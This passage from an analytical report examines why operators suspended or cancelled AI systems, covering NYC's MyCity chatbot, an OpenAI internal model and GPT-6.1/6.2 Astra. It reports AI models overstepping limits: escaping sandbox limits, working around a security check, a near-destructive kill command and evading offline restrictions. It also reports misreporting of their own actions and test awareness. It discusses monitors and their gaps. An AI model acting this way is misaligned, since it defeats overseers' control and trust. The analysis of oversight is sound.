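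City officials knew of the danger. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) reports that Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel about an Air Canada chatbot that had given a customer wrong information about refunds and led to a lawsuit. "That can't happen to government," he said. NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, who called the decision to leave the city's chatbot running "reckless and irresponsible".

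The city's chatbot stayed online until a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, took office. In January 2026 he called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended", with a link to the main city website. This was 22 months after The Markup reported that the chatbot was still running despite its errors.

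The official reason for closing the chatbot was money, but Mamdani put its cost at around half a million dollars, about 0.004% of a $12 billion budget gap, and said the saving would not close the gap. The city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on building the chatbot's foundations alone. If his figure referred mainly to that work, closing the chatbot could not recover the money. City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) describes his choice as an evocative example of waste.

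The reporting mattered in the end because a member of Mamdani's transition team had read it and suggested the chatbot to him as a possible cut. The errors alone had not led the Adams administration, which launched the chatbot, to close it. Adams had promised "the best chatbot system on the globe", so a shutdown would have meant admitting a public failure. An operator can reduce this problem by giving someone whose reputation does not depend on a feature the power to suspend it.

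The people the chatbot could harm were also in a poor position to complain. A waiter whose employer takes part of her tips has no way to know that a chatbot told the employer this was legal. The employer may not discover the mistake until an inspector visits. Without the journalists' tests, the city might have received very few complaints.

### An OpenAI model paused during internal use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused and later restored access to a model that only its own staff could use. The model could work alone on a problem for very long periods, and OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

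During limited use under monitoring, staff saw failures that the tests before deployment had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and told the user, but this model often kept trying. It sometimes acted outside the limits of its test environment, and it worked around a security check that had blocked it. In some cases each action looked acceptable alone, but the sequence led to a result that OpenAI would not have approved. A detector that scores one action at a time can miss such a failure, just as persona drift can be missed when looking at a single reply.

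OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, after finding that its models got worse at this over time.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

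To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

This return is better documented than Apple's because OpenAI tested the repaired system on the kind of case that had caused the pause. But the post doesn't give the number of situations or the share that the monitor caught, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is. OpenAI also notes that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. A replay in which the model behaves well does not test the monitor, since there is nothing to catch.

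The severity ratings also call for some caution. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. An operator should rate such an action by the harm it could have done, because the command may run next time.

OpenAI says it deliberately made its safeguards strict at first and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. A user can tell the model to continue after a false alarm. Each adjustment can change the monitor's recall as well as its false positive rate, so the company would need to repeat the replays each time.

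### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped before release

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had received the model, so this was not a suspension. The company had planned to release it in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model as planned.

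Internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the difficulty of keeping a model within its permissions without making it give up too easily. The model had improved at finishing difficult tasks, so an average over all the tests could have hidden the two declines.

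After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had promised to let failings such as deception block a launch even when other results looked good. It appears to have kept that promise here, although the timing was bad for the company. The announcement came a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often launched products. Customers were less affected, because they kept GPT-6 Astra and lost only whatever the new version would have added.

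Publicity may still have affected the decision. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and the Australian government and the United Nations had found that OpenAI's agents used similar techniques to get into their websites. Mint reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release. Even so, OpenAI was answering questions about the incidents, which gave it more reason than usual to reject a model that exceeded its permissions in tests.

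On 17 November, seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of its safety tests. According to that summary, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

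That resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged the new problem milder, or the safeguards around the model stronger, but it published no threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard both times. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in deployment, so two models with equal scores may still behave differently once deployed.

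### What made the operators act

| Case | Failure | Who noticed | Time to act | First response | Final response | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's news summaries | False headlines under publishers' names | The BBC, other journalists and readers | About a month after the BBC complained | Promise of a clearer label | Suspension for news and entertainment apps; return after eight months | "Improvements", not specified |
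| Grok on X | Antisemitic replies | xAI's staff and users of X | 16 hours after the update | Bot disabled | Old code removed | Repair of the code |
| Gemma in AI Studio | Invented criminal allegations | The senator they concerned | Removed by 3 November 2025 | Removal from AI Studio | API access continued | None in Google's explanation |
| MyCity chatbot | Wrong legal advice | Journalists | About 22 months | Disclaimer and narrower scope | Permanent closure | None, since the closure was final |
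| OpenAI's internal model | Actions beyond its limits | OpenAI's staff | Not published | Access paused | Limited access with a new monitor | Tests on recreated incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (before release) | Dishonest reports and actions without permission | OpenAI's testers | Before launch | Release cancelled | Successor released after seven weeks | A safety standard without published figures |

No operator in the table justified its decision with a published failure rate. Apple, Google and New York acted after outsiders had found the errors. OpenAI relied on its own tests and monitoring, but described the results in words. xAI's staff saw the bad replies themselves, although anyone on X could see them too.

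Severity explains part of the pattern. Operators don't need to estimate how often a bot praises Hitler before switching it off, whereas OpenAI could patch its models' goblin habit while people kept using them. But severity doesn't explain why New York left its chatbot running, because the city had examples in 2024 of the chatbot advising people to take workers' tips or refuse tenants, which can do lasting harm.

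The complainant's influence also seems to have mattered. The BBC could report its own complaint to a large audience, and a senator could question Google at a hearing. New York's workers and tenants had journalists on their side, but the city could ignore criticism more easily than Apple could, because business owners had no competing city government to turn to. This interpretation rests on a few cases, and other explanations are possible. For instance, Apple could suspend one category of a minor feature without giving up the whole product.

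Publicity is a poor substitute for measurement because it depends on who notices an error and who listens. A false headline is easy to share as a screenshot, and Grok's replies were public from the start, but a wrong answer about tips reaches one person, who may well believe it. An operator that waits for a public complaint will therefore tend to act sooner on errors that are easy to share than on the most harmful ones.

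Even a fast detector needs people ready to act. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got round a restriction meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models, and by mid-November it had resumed training with their internet access cut off, as Bloomberg reports. That condition is easier to check than a promise of better behaviour, because engineers can test the network without relying on the model.

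These cases are also a biased sample, since the public rarely hears about a suspension that worked quickly. Suppose that operators suspend features 1,000 times in a year, 900 times after an internal alarm and 100 times after an outside complaint. If 1% of the suspensions that began with an alarm and 40% of those that began with a complaint become public, the public will hear about 9 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Complaints would then seem to cause 82% of suspensions, although they cause only 10%.

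The real percentages are unknown. A shop that switches off its refund replies for an afternoon has no reason to announce it, and Google and Apple may have made many similar suspensions that nobody outside the companies noticed. Operators could correct this by publishing a count of all their suspensions, with the trigger and duration of each, even without details of the faults.
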